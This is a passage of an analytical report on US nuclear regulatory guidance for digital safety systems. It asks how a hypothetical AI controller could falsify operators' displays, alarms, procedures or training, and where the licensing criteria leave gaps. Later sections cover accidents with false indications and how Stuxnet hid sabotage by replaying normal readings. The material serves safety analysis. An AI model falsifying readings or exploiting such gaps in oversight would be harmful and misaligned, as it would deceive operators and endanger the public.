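Two proposals come closer to the policy. The first, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), would adopt a newer engineering standard for safety systems and require designers by regulation to address common-cause failures that could defeat a safety function. The NRC cited the 2023 policy and the 2024 guidance as current in this December 2025 proposal. The proposed clause applies to any source of common-cause failure, while the guidance covers only design defects.

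The second is a 553-page licensing overhaul proposed in July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that it would define "beyond design basis" events for the first time in that part of the regulations. This could affect digital common-cause failures, which the policy treats as beyond design basis and therefore lets applicants analyse with realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. The overhaul would also let applicants justify departures from the NRC's General Design Criteria in a licence application instead of seeking separate exemptions. Those criteria call for diversity in protection systems and limit their connections to control systems. The four points could therefore survive while exceptions to the criteria behind them become easier to obtain. The NRC's chairman was aiming for the commissioners to review a final rule around the end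 of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Point 4 in detail

Reviewers should accept a plant's displays and manual controls under Point 4 if they meet six criteria, which the NRC letters a to f:

- **a.** The manual actions are feasible and reliable, and a human-factors evaluation demonstrates this.
- **b.** The application identifies a minimum set of displays and controls in the control room. With that set, operators can start the critical safety functions and monitor and control the quantities that support them.
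- **c.** Procedures approved by the plant's licensee prescribe the actions, and operators receive appropriate training.
- **d.** The manual controls are in the main control room and operate a whole system or division (one of the redundant sets of safety equipment).
- **e.** Any equipment that is not safety related is good and reliable enough to support the action under the conditions of the event.
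- **f.** The displays and controls are independent and diverse from the equipment that performs the same functions in the digital system, and the postulated common-cause failures do not affect them.

Criterion f is the test of independence. In this guidance, "independent and diverse" means unlikely to be subject to the same common-cause failure. Nuclear Automation Engineering, a company that commented on a 2020 draft, wanted the NRC to make clear that a backup display had to be free of the main system's design defects but did not have to be electrically separate from it. The final wording is close to this request. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* reports that when the industry later complained that "diverse" was misleading, staff kept the word and spelled out the same meaning.

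As an example of how to make a manual control independent, the guidance says to connect it to the safety equipment downstream of anything that the common-cause failure could affect. If an operator's switch sends a request to the same computer that normally opens a valve, the switch does nothing when the computer freezes. A switch wired between the computer and the valve still works.

There is no matching example for displays. Information travels in the opposite direction, so the equivalent backup display would take its signal upstream of the vulnerable computer, between the sensor and the processor. A plant could follow the advice on switches and still have a backup display that depends on the main computer's output. Such a display should fail criterion f, but a reviewer would have to notice the dependence.

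The displays and controls do not have to be safety grade or hardwired, so a second computer system can qualify if it is good enough and unlikely to share the first one's defects. This gives designers of fully digital control rooms a practical way to comply, but it also means the backup display may run on software that another system can access.

If an applicant proposes a different approach, the NRC still expects criteria a, c, e and f to apply wherever the equipment is. Most of the flexibility is in the minimum set of control-room equipment (b) and the location and type of controls (d). If a proposal fails to meet any one of the six criteria, the applicant has to show that the plant is as safe as one where operators can certainly start and monitor the critical functions. On location, a draft stated that equipment outside the main control room could not satisfy Point 4. The Nuclear Energy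 Institute objected that this contradicted the commissioners' decision to allow alternatives. NRC staff disagreed but replaced the sentence with a more flexible one.

### How a manual action earns credit

Safety analysts can rely on an operator's action only if the crew can perform it in time and does so consistently. The NRC calls such an action "feasible and reliable", and the applicant has to support that claim with a human-factors evaluation.

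The main comparison is between the time available before the plant suffers harm and the time the crew needs. Nuclear Automation Engineering criticised the 2020 draft for calling only for enough time for operators to determine that they need to act, and argued that there must also be a margin for carrying out the action. The 2024 guidance calls for operators to act soon enough to mitigate the event effectively and refers reviewers to separate human-factors guidance for the evaluation.

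A false display can use up the time margin. In the previous section's tank example, an operator who learns of the falling level after four minutes has one minute left for a two-minute job, even when working as fast as operators did in the trials used to justify crediting the action. Those trials are therefore good evidence only if the operator's information is as accurate in a real event as it was in the trials.

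The guidance addresses this by also applying the diversity test to the equipment operators use to take the action. Reviewers should consider whether the controls and the "supporting indications" are unlikely to share a common-cause failure with the automatic equipment that performs the same function. A hardwired switch would not be enough if the operator relied on a display shared with the automatic equipment.

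Reviewers should also consider false indications. The NRC gives the example of an emergency cooling system that starts only partly while the display shows that it started successfully. Operators might take longer to sort this out than if the system had sent no start signal. The NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19* records that staff removed the discussion of partial failures from a draft of the previous revision and restored this passage after Nuclear Automation Engineering objected.

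### Failures that only mislead the operators

The guidance on annunciators, the alarm panels in a control room, comes closest to the problem of an AI that supplies the displays. If a plant replaces analogue annunciators with digital ones, a common-cause failure might leave every protective function working but stop operators from taking necessary actions.

The NRC describes two ways to estimate how much risk the failure adds. The applicant can set the probability that operators fail to perform the required actions to 1, or recalculate the chance of human error and justify the new figure, for example by showing that other indicators would let the crew diagnose the plant's state. The failure counts as not risk significant if it adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity.

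A calculation for core damage shows how much the results can differ. Suppose an event that requires a manual action happens once in 100,000 years, and the core is damaged if the crew does not act. Suppose also that the crew misses the action 1 time in 100 when the alarms work.

| Assumption about the crew when the alarms fail | Chance of missing the action | Added core damage frequency per year | Below the NRC's limit? |
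|---|---|---|---|
| The crew always fails | 1 | 9.9 in a million | No |
| Other indicators help the crew | 0.05 | 0.4 in a million | Yes |

The pessimistic assumption gives a result almost ten times the limit. With the lower, recalculated figure, the failure is not risk significant, and ordinary design and testing are enough to address it. The difference depends entirely on the other indicators, so if an AI controller supplies those as well as the alarms, an applicant has little basis for using the lower figure.

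Assuming that failure is certain is the same as setting *f* to 1 in the previous section's formula, which means that every controller failure also keeps the operator from noticing it. This is a sensible starting point for a controller that might deceive its operators, and the NRC already accepts this method. However, both the annunciator passage and the formula leave out harmful actions that operators take in response to a false alarm.

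The Nuclear Energy Institute thought the NRC relied too heavily on such pessimistic assumptions, and asked it to accept best estimates of how often digital common-cause failures happen. NRC staff refused because there was too little experience to support them, and there is far less experience with AI controllers.

### Design defects and other causes

The guidance uses "common-cause failure" only for failures caused by a latent design defect, which is a hidden mistake in hardware, software or logic. Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that a random fault in a shared processor or network is much more likely than a design defect to disable several functions at once. NRC staff agreed that such faults could cause common-cause failures, but said that other guidance covered them.

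The NRC also handles deliberate interference separately. It proposed changes to its security rules in 2026, partly to accommodate digital systems. Under the 2024 guidance, reviewers check only that a safety system's cybersecurity features do not make the system less reliable. Designers who include such features should block any electronic path for unauthorised access, for instance with a one-way device like Purdue's data diode.

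Research on operators is divided in the same way. The NRC's December 2025 report on degraded instrumentation excludes sabotage and cyberattack. It also concentrates on plant operations and largely leaves out maintenance, although its researchers recognise that maintenance contributes significantly to degraded equipment. NRC reviewers use the resulting guidelines to judge whether a control room helps operators detect failed displays and switch to backups. The guidelines are therefore based on no research into deliberately falsified displays and little into problems introduced gradually through maintenance.

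An AI controller that falsifies readings is hard to classify under this scheme, because it is not an intruder. A reviewer could reasonably treat its behaviour as a latent design defect, since a learned tendency to show false readings in rare conditions could go undetected in testing and appear only when those conditions occur.

The analysis generally assumes that a defect affects only the part of the plant's systems that contains it. Analysts divide the systems into "blocks", chosen so that a failure inside one does not spread to the others, and reviewers may then assume that diverse blocks work as designed. Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that this approach fails for systems that act when they shouldn't, because the analyst has to trace the wrong output to every other block that uses it. The objection is stronger for an AI controller, because many other blocks may use its output.

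Under the guidance, unwanted actions should also be evident. If a pump starts for no reason, the instruments on the pump should show it. This does not hold if the AI controller started the pump and also supplies its status display.

NRC staff recognise that information can carry a failure from one system to another. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked why a one-way link from a safety system to an ordinary system needed any analysis, since nothing could travel back to the safety system. Staff declined to give such links a blanket exemption, and replied that "shared information can also be a potential source of failures". On that reasoning, a reviewer could ask an applicant to trace where an AI controller's output goes.

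### What the text would require of an AI controller

Scrutiny depends first on the system's importance to safety. An AI controller that moved control rods or feedwater valves would probably fall into the middle of three categories, which includes ordinary equipment that can change the reactor's power and start an accident if it fails. For that category, an applicant may use a less rigorous assessment based on the system's design features, the quality of its development and its operating record. If the AI connects to more important equipment, reviewers should apply the methods suited to that equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the guidance to cover only safety-related systems, which would have excluded many AI controllers, but NRC staff refused.

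An applicant can also rule out a common-cause failure by testing, but an AI controller would have almost no chance of passing. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A controller with ten inputs, each tested at only 100 levels, has 100 billion billion combinations. At a million tests per second, testing every combination would take about three million years, without counting sequences. The applicant would therefore need a diverse backup or some other protection, such as an independent watchdog timer that puts equipment into a safe state.

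If the AI controller is the "proposed digital system" in Point 4 and also supplies the operators' information, the text protects some links between the plant and the operator much better than others.

**Sensors.** The six criteria do not explicitly require separate sensors. An analogue sensor could feed both the AI and a meter. If its signal split before reaching the AI, the AI could not alter the meter's reading. A digital sensor is riskier if the AI manages its settings. For systems that rely on internal diversity, the NRC says that the diverse portions must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. This condition would cover an AI tool that calibrated both sets of instruments, but it is not among the Point 4 criteria, so a reviewer would have to infer it from criterion f.

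Criterion f would prevent the AI's own screens from serving as the Point 4 displays. The plant would need other displays for that minimum set, but the AI could still supply every other screen. None of the criteria covers which display the crew should believe if the displays disagree. If the applicant were instead proposing a new digital protection system, and the AI ran separately on different equipment, the AI's screens might count as the diverse displays because they would be unlikely to share the protection system's defects.

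Criterion c covers who approves a procedure but not who writes it, so an AI could draft the instructions for the manual backup if the licensee approved them. A computer-based procedure that ran on the AI would be harder to justify under Point 3, which requires the equipment that supports a credited manual action to be diverse from the automatic equipment. A paper copy of the same AI-written text would avoid that objection, though it would still contain any errors in the text.

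The criteria require operators to receive "appropriate training". They do not prevent the AI from writing the training scenarios or explaining the plant's physics, even if it teaches crews to distrust the independent meters.

An AI adviser isn't part of the minimum set of displays, so it could advise operators during an event without counting as backup equipment. The NRC might still have to consider it when estimating risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to limit that estimate to actions intended to compensate for the failure, but NRC staff insisted in their response on considering all operator actions that the failure affects. Bad advice from a faulty AI would affect many operator actions.

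Displays are the only one of these links that Point 4 clearly protects, because the policy mainly covers equipment rather than everything the controller can affect.

### International practice and the case for the present approach

Regulators in other countries take a similar approach to the American one. When a member of the public asked why an earlier revision cited only American sources, staff replied that it was consistent with a common position that regulators from several countries had developed through the Nuclear Energy Agency in 2013, and that it drew indirectly on standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The common position's title limits it to common-cause failures "caused by software within digital safety systems". This is the same kind of fault that the American approach starts from, so the common position would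 not clearly cover an AI controller outside the safety system.

It makes sense to concentrate on design defects because reviewers can inspect two devices and find out whether they share software, components or power. They have no comparable way to establish whether an AI would deceive its operators. The policy also doesn't require knowing how likely a failure is, since the applicant can assume that the digital system fails and then show what the operators would have left. The same exercise would be useful for an AI controller.

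Stricter separation would cost money and might discourage useful upgrades. Dorman wrote that digital technology makes plants more reliable and that the NRC had used the existing policy successfully. Nuclear Automation Engineering argued that separating all monitoring from automation within the safety system was an unnecessary expense because the backup displays and controls were sufficient. This argument is persuasive for design defects if the backup is unaffected by them.

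In many plants, the same equipment, such as a separately wired analogue meter, would protect against both design defects and falsification by an AI controller. But a second computer from another manufacturer, with its own sensors, could also meet criterion f, even if the AI managed its software updates. Reviewers could close much of this gap by also asking whether the AI controller could use any of its authorized access to change the reading on each backup display.

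## Accidents in which operators trusted false or silent indications

The licensing criteria leave open which display a crew should believe when two disagree, but accident records show what crews have done. In most of the accidents below, the operators had working manual controls but misunderstood what was happening, so they either left the controls alone or used them in ways that made matters worse. None of these accidents involved an AI controller, and nobody was trying to deceive the operators.

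### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurised-water reactor in Pennsylvania. The water in the reactor could no longer lose its heat through the steam generators, so the pressure rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened to let out steam. The reactor shut down automatically and the pressure fell. The valve should have closed about ten seconds after it opened, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water drained out through it for more than two hours.

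The crew judged this valve's position mainly by a light on the control panel. The light was on while an electric current held the valve open, so when the current stopped, the light went out and the crew concluded that the valve had closed. The plant had installed the light after a relief valve stuck open a year earlier, but it showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. In the terms used earlier for AI controllers, the light was wholly within the control system's reach, because the command that should have closed the valve also switched off the light.

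About two minutes into the accident, the low pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps. They added about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute, more than enough to make up for the leak. Within a few minutes an operator had stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The operators were relying on a different instrument, which was working properly. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so they judged it from the pressuriser, a tall tank in which a cushion of steam above the water keeps the system's pressure steady. Normally, if there is plenty of water in the pressuriser, there is plenty in the reactor. The operators had also learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small change in temperature can cause a large jump in pressure. The pressuriser level was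 rising fast, so they cut the flow.

The water level in the pressuriser usually rose and fell with the level in the reactor, but it no longer did. The open valve was at the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser and out through the valve. The pressuriser could therefore fill up while the reactor lost water. The operators had no specific training in the dangers of this kind of boiling.

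Several other readings pointed to the leak:

| Reading | What it meant | Why the crew discounted or missed it |
|---|---|---|
| About 280 °F (140 °C) in the pipe leading away from the relief valve | Hot fluid was still passing through the valve | The pipe had run hot before the accident because of a small leak |
| High pressure in the tank that collected the discharge | The tank was filling, and its safety disc burst after 15 minutes | The gauge was on a panel behind the main console |
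| Low reactor pressure together with a rising pressuriser level | The reactor's water was boiling | Training had taught the crew to judge the water by the level |

Under the plant's emergency procedure, a discharge pipe temperature above 200 °F indicated an open valve. But the operators were used to readings near that figure, and they expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve opened and closed normally.

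More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A printer logged the alarms one line at a time. It fell more than two hours behind and at one point jammed, so the crew could not use the log to work out what had happened first. They also missed two lights that correctly showed that valves on the emergency feedwater supply were shut. A maintenance tag hung over one of the lights, and an operator took eight minutes to discover the problem.

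Steam in the pipes made the main coolant pumps vibrate, so the operators shut them down to prevent damage, the last two after about 100 minutes. This would have been reasonable if the reactor had been full of water, but it was not, so the core soon began to overheat.

At about 6:20, a supervisor who had recently arrived suspected that the relief valve was leaking and ordered an operator to close the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe. This stopped the leak, and the pressure began to recover. The supervisor had the same instruments as everyone else but had not spent two hours attributing their readings to harmless causes.

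Even then the crew did not accept how badly the core was damaged. Thermocouples just above the fuel measured temperature as a small voltage, but the plant's computer printed only question marks for temperatures above 700 °F. Technicians bypassed the computer by connecting a meter to the thermocouple wires. Some readings were above 2,000 °F and others were implausibly low, so the engineer in charge distrusted them all. The high readings were correct, and about half of the core melted.

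The manual controls worked throughout. Closing the block valve in the first few minutes would have stopped the leak, and the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the injection pumps running. Instead, the human backup overrode automatic protection that was working correctly, which is the second danger described earlier for an operator with false information.

The crew had several readings that the misleading light could not affect, including one that bypassed the computer, but each had an explanation that fitted what the crew already believed. This is evidence that a few independent instruments may not be enough to expose a false display.

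### Sensors and calculated values that were wrong

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to install a more direct indication of whether a relief valve was open, but position sensors can fail too. The NRC's December 2025 report on degraded instrumentation lists an event at Dresden Unit 2 in Illinois in which a failed sensor showed a relief valve closed while it was stuck open. The rising temperature of the torus, a large ring-shaped pool that condenses the escaping steam, surprised the operators. At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, a similar false indication coincided with a power supply failure that degraded the computer displays the crew normally used to monitor containment temperature and reactor cooling. This left the crew with fewer ways to check the false reading, and their procedures did not cover wrong valve indications in enough detail to help.

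Software can also mislead operators by calculating a wrong value. In June 2006, a software error at St. Lucie Unit 2 in Florida made the feedwater flow figure slightly too low. The plant calculates its power from that flow and the heat the water picks up, so the indicated power was also too low, and an operator raised the reactor above its licensed limit. The manual control worked correctly. Neutron detectors also measure power, but staff periodically adjust their readings to match the heat calculation, so an error in the calculation can spread to an instrument that looks independent of it.

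### Alarm panels that failed silently

The crew at Three Mile Island had too many alarms, but other crews have had none without realising it. The same NRC report summarises a 1996 review by Galletti, which includes a case where a control room's overhead alarm tiles locked up for more than an hour before anybody noticed. The summary does not name the plant, but the details match an event at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey on 13 December 1992.

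The alarm system at the Salem nuclear plant stalled while the reactor was at full power. The plant had recently replaced its analogue alarm system with a digital one that had 35 microprocessors. The NRC's *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993) attributes the stall to an operator who mistyped commands while trying to get status data from a workstation. A selector switch was in the wrong position, and the mistyped characters happened to be valid commands on a high-priority link. The alarm computer accepted them, stopped communicating with everything else, including the alarm tiles, and waited for more input. An NRC inspection team could not establish who had typed the commands or whether it was an accident.

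The crew saw steady alarm tiles, just as on an uneventful shift. After about 90 minutes an alarm typewriter printed a change of status, and somebody noticed that the matching tile had not responded. The crew rebooted the computer and had the alarms back within two minutes. Without the typewriter and an alarm that happened to come in, the failure could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The other instruments and all of the manual controls still worked, and the inspectors found no safety consequences. They blamed a design that gave other tasks priority over showing alarms and did not indicate its own failure. The operators also had no training in routinely checking that the alarms worked.

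During the inspection, a simulator crew handled several events well without the overhead alarms. This is reassuring about crews that know their alarms have failed but, assuming the simulator crew knew, it is weaker evidence about crews that don't.

The year after the Salem event, Ibarra (1993), an NRC engineer, collected similar events in *Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events*. One occurred at Callaway in Missouri, two months before Salem's. Operators there were already dealing with a faulty alarm system and believed that part of it still worked, but every main control room alarm had failed at one in the morning. Engineers found this out two days later from recorded data. Salem's other reactor lost its alarms in October 1995 while it was shut down for refuelling, according to the Laka Foundation's *Salem Unit 1 Loss of Control Room Annunciators*.

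Operators behave differently when the loss of information is obvious. At Nine Mile Point Unit 2 in New York in 1991, an electrical fault disabled all the control room alarms, the plant computers and the display of control rod positions just as the reactor tripped. The crew could not confirm that the rods had gone in, so they acted as though the rods had not. The rods had in fact gone in, and the caution did no harm.

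A frozen screen can be more dangerous than a silent alarm panel, because operators may keep adjusting equipment while they wait for the screen to respond. The NRC report cites a chemical plant where an overloaded control computer stopped updating its displays during a disturbance. The operators did not know this and moved valves fully open or shut while watching for an effect. This made the disturbance worse, and the unit went into an emergency shutdown when relief valves lifted.

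Human-factors researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow automated output, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, without checking other evidence. An operator at Salem who wondered why the panel was silent would have had to test it, and no procedure called for that.

### The 2003 blackout

A similar silent failure contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. This time, outsiders with accurate information kept phoning the control room.

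The blackout started in Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of April 2004, describes how the utility's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single alarm. New data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the main computer running the software failed, and the system automatically moved everything to a backup computer, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

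The operators received no alarms, and nothing warned them that the alarm system was down. Their screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds but at times took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts on the wall kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid value, and the investigators found no sign that anybody noticed. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major power lines short-circuited against overgrown trees and shut down.

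The crew could have found this out by checking the control system's measurements screen by screen, since these generally stayed accurate after the alarms failed. They did not do so because they thought the alarms would alert them to any problem. A few charts had their own analogue connections and worked all afternoon. But like the unalterable flow meter in the tank example, these independent charts measured the wrong thing, mostly the grid's frequency, which is of little use for spotting a lost line.

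Telephone calls gave the operators better evidence than their alarm system did. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about a line between the two networks that had briefly tripped. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Other calls came from a nuclear plant that had seen signs of nearby line trips, from the regional bodies that coordinate the grid, and from FirstEnergy's own staff elsewhere. According to the Task Force, the operators used their outdated picture of the network to discount the calls. No operator compared a report with the actual state of the circuit breakers until American Electric Power reported that a line had tripped and stayed out.

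FirstEnergy's computer staff had known something was wrong since 14:20, when the failing equipment automatically paged them. They restarted the main computer at 15:08, and its diagnostics indicated that every process was running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in, and first learned that they weren't when an operator told them at 15:42.

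The Midwest grid coordinator, which oversaw FirstEnergy's network, also lacked full information. It received signals that circuit breakers had opened, but its displays did not link them to the loss of a line, and its own analysis software was not working properly that afternoon. An outside caller may therefore have incomplete information even when independent of the failed system.

The operators could still control the network remotely. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the report of the industry's reliability council, finds that if they had known their alarms had failed, they could have detected the first line failure shortly after 15:05 on displays that were still available. Cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before another major line failed at 16:05 would probably have prevented the collapse. By the time the operators understood the problem, they had little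 time and fewer options. They considered restarting the whole control system, the only real way to fix the alarms, but decided that the network was too fragile for them to lose their screens during the restart.

### A second opinion from the same source

The FirstEnergy operators had independent reports and rejected them. On Aeroperú flight 603, the crew accepted a second opinion that was not independent.

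A Boeing 757 took off from Lima, Peru, shortly after midnight on 2 October 1996. Its altimeters, airspeed indicators and air-data computers all depended on static ports, small openings in the aircraft's skin that sense outside air pressure. Maintenance staff had left adhesive tape over the ports, and nobody noticed it before departure, according to the official findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Salvagers later found tape on three of the ports, the aviation journalist Ramon Lopez reported at the time. The aircraft had more than one altimeter, but the tape could make them all fail together.

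The pilots realised almost at once that their instruments were unreliable, declared an emergency and asked the air traffic controller for their altitude. Fear of Landing's *“It must be fictitious!” Aeroperu 603* recounts that at one point the controller confirmed they were at 4,000 feet, which matched the altimeter. But the controller's screen displayed the altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder, which got it from the taped ports. Ladkin (1996), who collected press reports during the investigation, noted this dependence within weeks of the crash. The radar measured the aircraft's position independently, so the controller could give sound directions but had no independent reading of its altitude.

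The cockpit had two sources of information that did not depend on the static ports. A radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the surface below, triggered the spoken warning "Too Low Terrain", and a vane that senses the angle of the airflow triggered the stall warning. But AVweb's *Close-Up* also lists overspeed warnings on the recording, and an aircraft flying low can hardly be too fast and too slow at the same time. An airspeed indicator compares the pressure of the oncoming air with the pressure at the static ports. If the ports hold air at the lower pressure of a higher altitude, the difference is too large and the indicated speed is too high. The overspeed warnings were therefore probably false and the stall warnings true, but the pilots had to work this out at night over the sea, with alarms sounding continuously.

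The Aeroperu pilots flew into the water 29 minutes after take-off. The captain's altimeter showed about 9,500 feet at impact, according to an unnamed US official cited by Ladkin, and *The Aeroperu B757 Accident* reports that salvagers recovered altimeters stuck above 9,000 feet. All 70 people on board died. The engines and flight controls would have let the pilots climb if they had believed the terrain warnings.

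This crew distrusted their displays and asked somebody outside, as a careful operator should. The agreement between the air traffic controller and the altimeter must have looked like confirmation, and it may have made the true warnings harder to believe. An operator in a power plant who telephones the turbine hall could be misled in the same way if the colleague there reads the answer from a tablet fed by the same AI instead of looking at the machine.

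### The water level at Fukushima Daiichi

An instrument can also give false readings when no computer or shared data source is involved. On the evening of 11 March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami had cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, operators at Unit 1 were in the dark and most of their instruments were not working. At about 21:20 they restored a water-level gauge with improvised battery power, and it falsely showed water about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. By 22:00 the reading had risen to more than half a metre.

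The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, later estimated that the water had dropped below the top of the fuel soon after 18:00 and below the bottom before 20:00. The fuel had probably been melting for some time when the crew got their first reassuring reading.

The gauge worked by comparing the weight of two columns of water. One was the water in the reactor vessel, with an unknown height *h*. The other was a reference column in a pipe outside the vessel, which should always have stayed full to a known height *H*. The difference in pressure between the bottoms of the two columns is

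Δ*p* = *ρg*(*H* − *h*)

where *ρ* is the density of water, here taken as equal in both columns, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The gauge turned this difference into a level:

level shown = *H* − Δ*p*/*ρg*

When the reference column is full, the gauge shows the true level, *h*. But the overheating reactor heated the surrounding containment, and water in the reference pipe boiled away. If the column has lost *x* metres of water, the pressure difference shrinks to *ρg*(*H* − *x* − *h*), and the gauge shows *h* + *x*, which is *x* metres too high. The same heat was destroying the core and raising the reading, so this too was a common-cause failure.

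Unit 1's isolation condenser, a cooling system that can run for hours without pumps, had done little or nothing since the tsunami. The emergency managers believed it was working, and a false reading that showed the water level above the fuel seemed to support their belief.

Radiation and pressure provided evidence independent of the gauge. Before 18:00, workers on their way to check the condenser had turned back because of unexpected radiation near the reactor building. Dose rates there were much higher by about 22:00, and an hour later they were rising in the turbine building too. Shortly before midnight, workers managed to measure the pressure in the containment and found it above the design limit. The site manager then concluded that the condenser could not be working. The crew and managers had used the independent evidence, but they took several hours to give it more weight than the gauge.

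Unlike at Three Mile Island, correct information would not have been enough to save the core, because most of the switches had no power and the pressure in the reactor was too high for a fire pump to force water in. But knowing the true water level might have led the managers to concentrate on Unit 1 sooner. In May 2011, after technicians had recalibrated the gauge, it showed water more than five metres below the top of the fuel.

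No AI could have falsified this gauge, but an instrument outside an AI's reach can still be inaccurate. Direct-reading instruments must also be designed to survive the accidents in which operators need them.

### How often this happens, and to whom

Investigators write long reports about accidents and short ones about near misses, so studying only well-known cases such as Three Mile Island and the blackout would give the impression that operators hardly ever recognise a false indication. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the emergency injection because the pressuriser level was rising, but after about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open, closed the block valve and avoided any damage to the core. It helped that the reactor was at only 9 per cent power. At Uljin Unit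 3 in South Korea, a software error started pumps and moved valves without any command, and the crew dealt with it without harm, according to the NRC.

Ibarra's 1993 study is a useful corrective to accident reports because it counted events whether or not they had consequences. He found 110 substantial losses of alarm systems or plant computers in about 800 reactor-years, or 0.14 per reactor each year. The average alarm-system loss lasted about two hours. He also reviewed 319 reports of reactor trips from 1991 and 1992 and found none that an operator would have prevented if a failed alarm had worked. He concluded that losing the alarms added little risk at normal power, partly because many important safety functions are automatic.

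That reason would not apply to a plant that relied on the operator as its only backup to an AI controller. The study also left out the risk during shutdown, when operators have to do more by hand, although more than half of the alarm losses occurred at shutdown or low power. The count of 110 events is probably too low, because only 20 of them appeared in the formal reports that plants send to the NRC, and a silent failure that nobody notices would not be recorded anywhere.

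Ibarra's figures also give a rough idea of how often a plant loses its alarms at the moment it is in trouble. At 0.1375 losses a year lasting two hours each, the alarms would be out for about 0.275 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 1 hour in 32,000. If alarm failures had nothing to do with other trouble, about 1 event in 32,000 should find the alarms out of action. The real coincidences were far more common:

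| Event | Approximate number in 800 reactor-years | Number with the alarms also lost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | 1,600 | 4 | 1 in 400 |
| Loss of power from the outside grid | 80 | 2 | 1 in 40 |

Alarm losses coincided with trips about 80 times as often as they would have if the failures were independent, and with grid failures about 800 times as often. The second ratio is probably so high because losing the grid can also cut power to the alarms. Both ratios could easily be off by several times, because they rest on only six coincidences and the count of losses mixes alarm systems with computers. They still support the earlier argument that multiplying two separate failure rates can badly underestimate the chance of both failures happening together.

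The alarm systems in that study were mostly simpler than today's. A later analysis that the NRC cites found 385 failures of digital equipment in plant reports from the five years starting in 1994. About a third affected the displays, alarms or controls that the operators used. A learned controller would have different faults, so neither study can be used to estimate its failure rate.

Accident records are an even poorer guide to deliberate deception. A fault corrupts only the indications it happens to affect. At Three Mile Island the discharge pipe stayed hot, at Salem the typewriter kept printing, and in Ohio neighbouring utilities could still telephone. Someone hiding a failure would try to remove such clues, as attackers on industrial plants have done. Crews that missed a fault despite these clues would probably do worse without them.

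In one respect, the records may understate how well operators could perform, because these crews had so little preparation. Neither Salem nor Callaway had given its operators simulator training for a loss of alarms, and the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned how boiling in the reactor would affect the pressuriser level. The operators of an AI-controlled plant could at least practise with displays that their instructors had falsified.

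## Attacks that falsified or removed what operators could see

Attackers have interfered with operators' information in at least two well-documented cases. At an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, malicious software interfered with machines while the readings looked normal. In Ukraine, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers while operators watched, and crews restored it by hand the same evening.

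### Stuxnet at Natanz

The plant at Natanz enriches uranium in thousands of gas centrifuges. Their rotors spin about a thousand times a second and break easily if the gas pressure or the speed is wrong. Stuxnet, the software aimed at the centrifuges, contained two separate attacks. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs them from the code and from film and photographs of the plant.

Stuxnet's earlier attack raised the gas pressure by interfering with the valves. While it did this, the software replayed a short recording of normal sensor readings in a loop to the control-room screens, the alarm software and the plant's legitimate control program. That program kept running but no longer affected the equipment. Stuxnet had taken over the controllers of the system that protected the centrifuges, so the operators and the automatic protection lost their true readings together.

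The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. Many accounts say it also replayed recordings, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a recording was unnecessary. The software suspended the normal control program, so any screen that took the speed from that controller would have kept showing the last value from before the attack, much like the frozen displays in the accident records.

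*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives a different account of how the speed attack stayed hidden, in which commands switched off the warnings built into the equipment that drives the motors. Both accounts could be right, because operators who received no warning could still have looked at a frozen value and been misled. However, Langner is not sure that any screen at Natanz displayed rotor speeds.

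The staff could presumably still have stopped the centrifuges, if only by cutting their power, but a person who sees steady pressure and constant speed has no reason to. Disturbing the process, as in the tank example, might have exposed the replayed recording, but operators rarely disturb a delicate process just to test the display. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) cites Stuxnet, among other cases, as background to a trial of falsified indicators with a reactor crew.

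### What the attackers could not hide

Stuxnet could not hide the sound of the centrifuges. Langner thinks staff in the hall should at some point have heard 164 or more of them slow down and speed up again, if they had taken off their protective headsets. How noticeable the change was depends on how far the rotors slowed. Langner describes an attack that brought them almost to a stop. Albright and colleagues point out that the rotors may have slowed so gradually that they lost less than a fifth of their speed before the attack ended.

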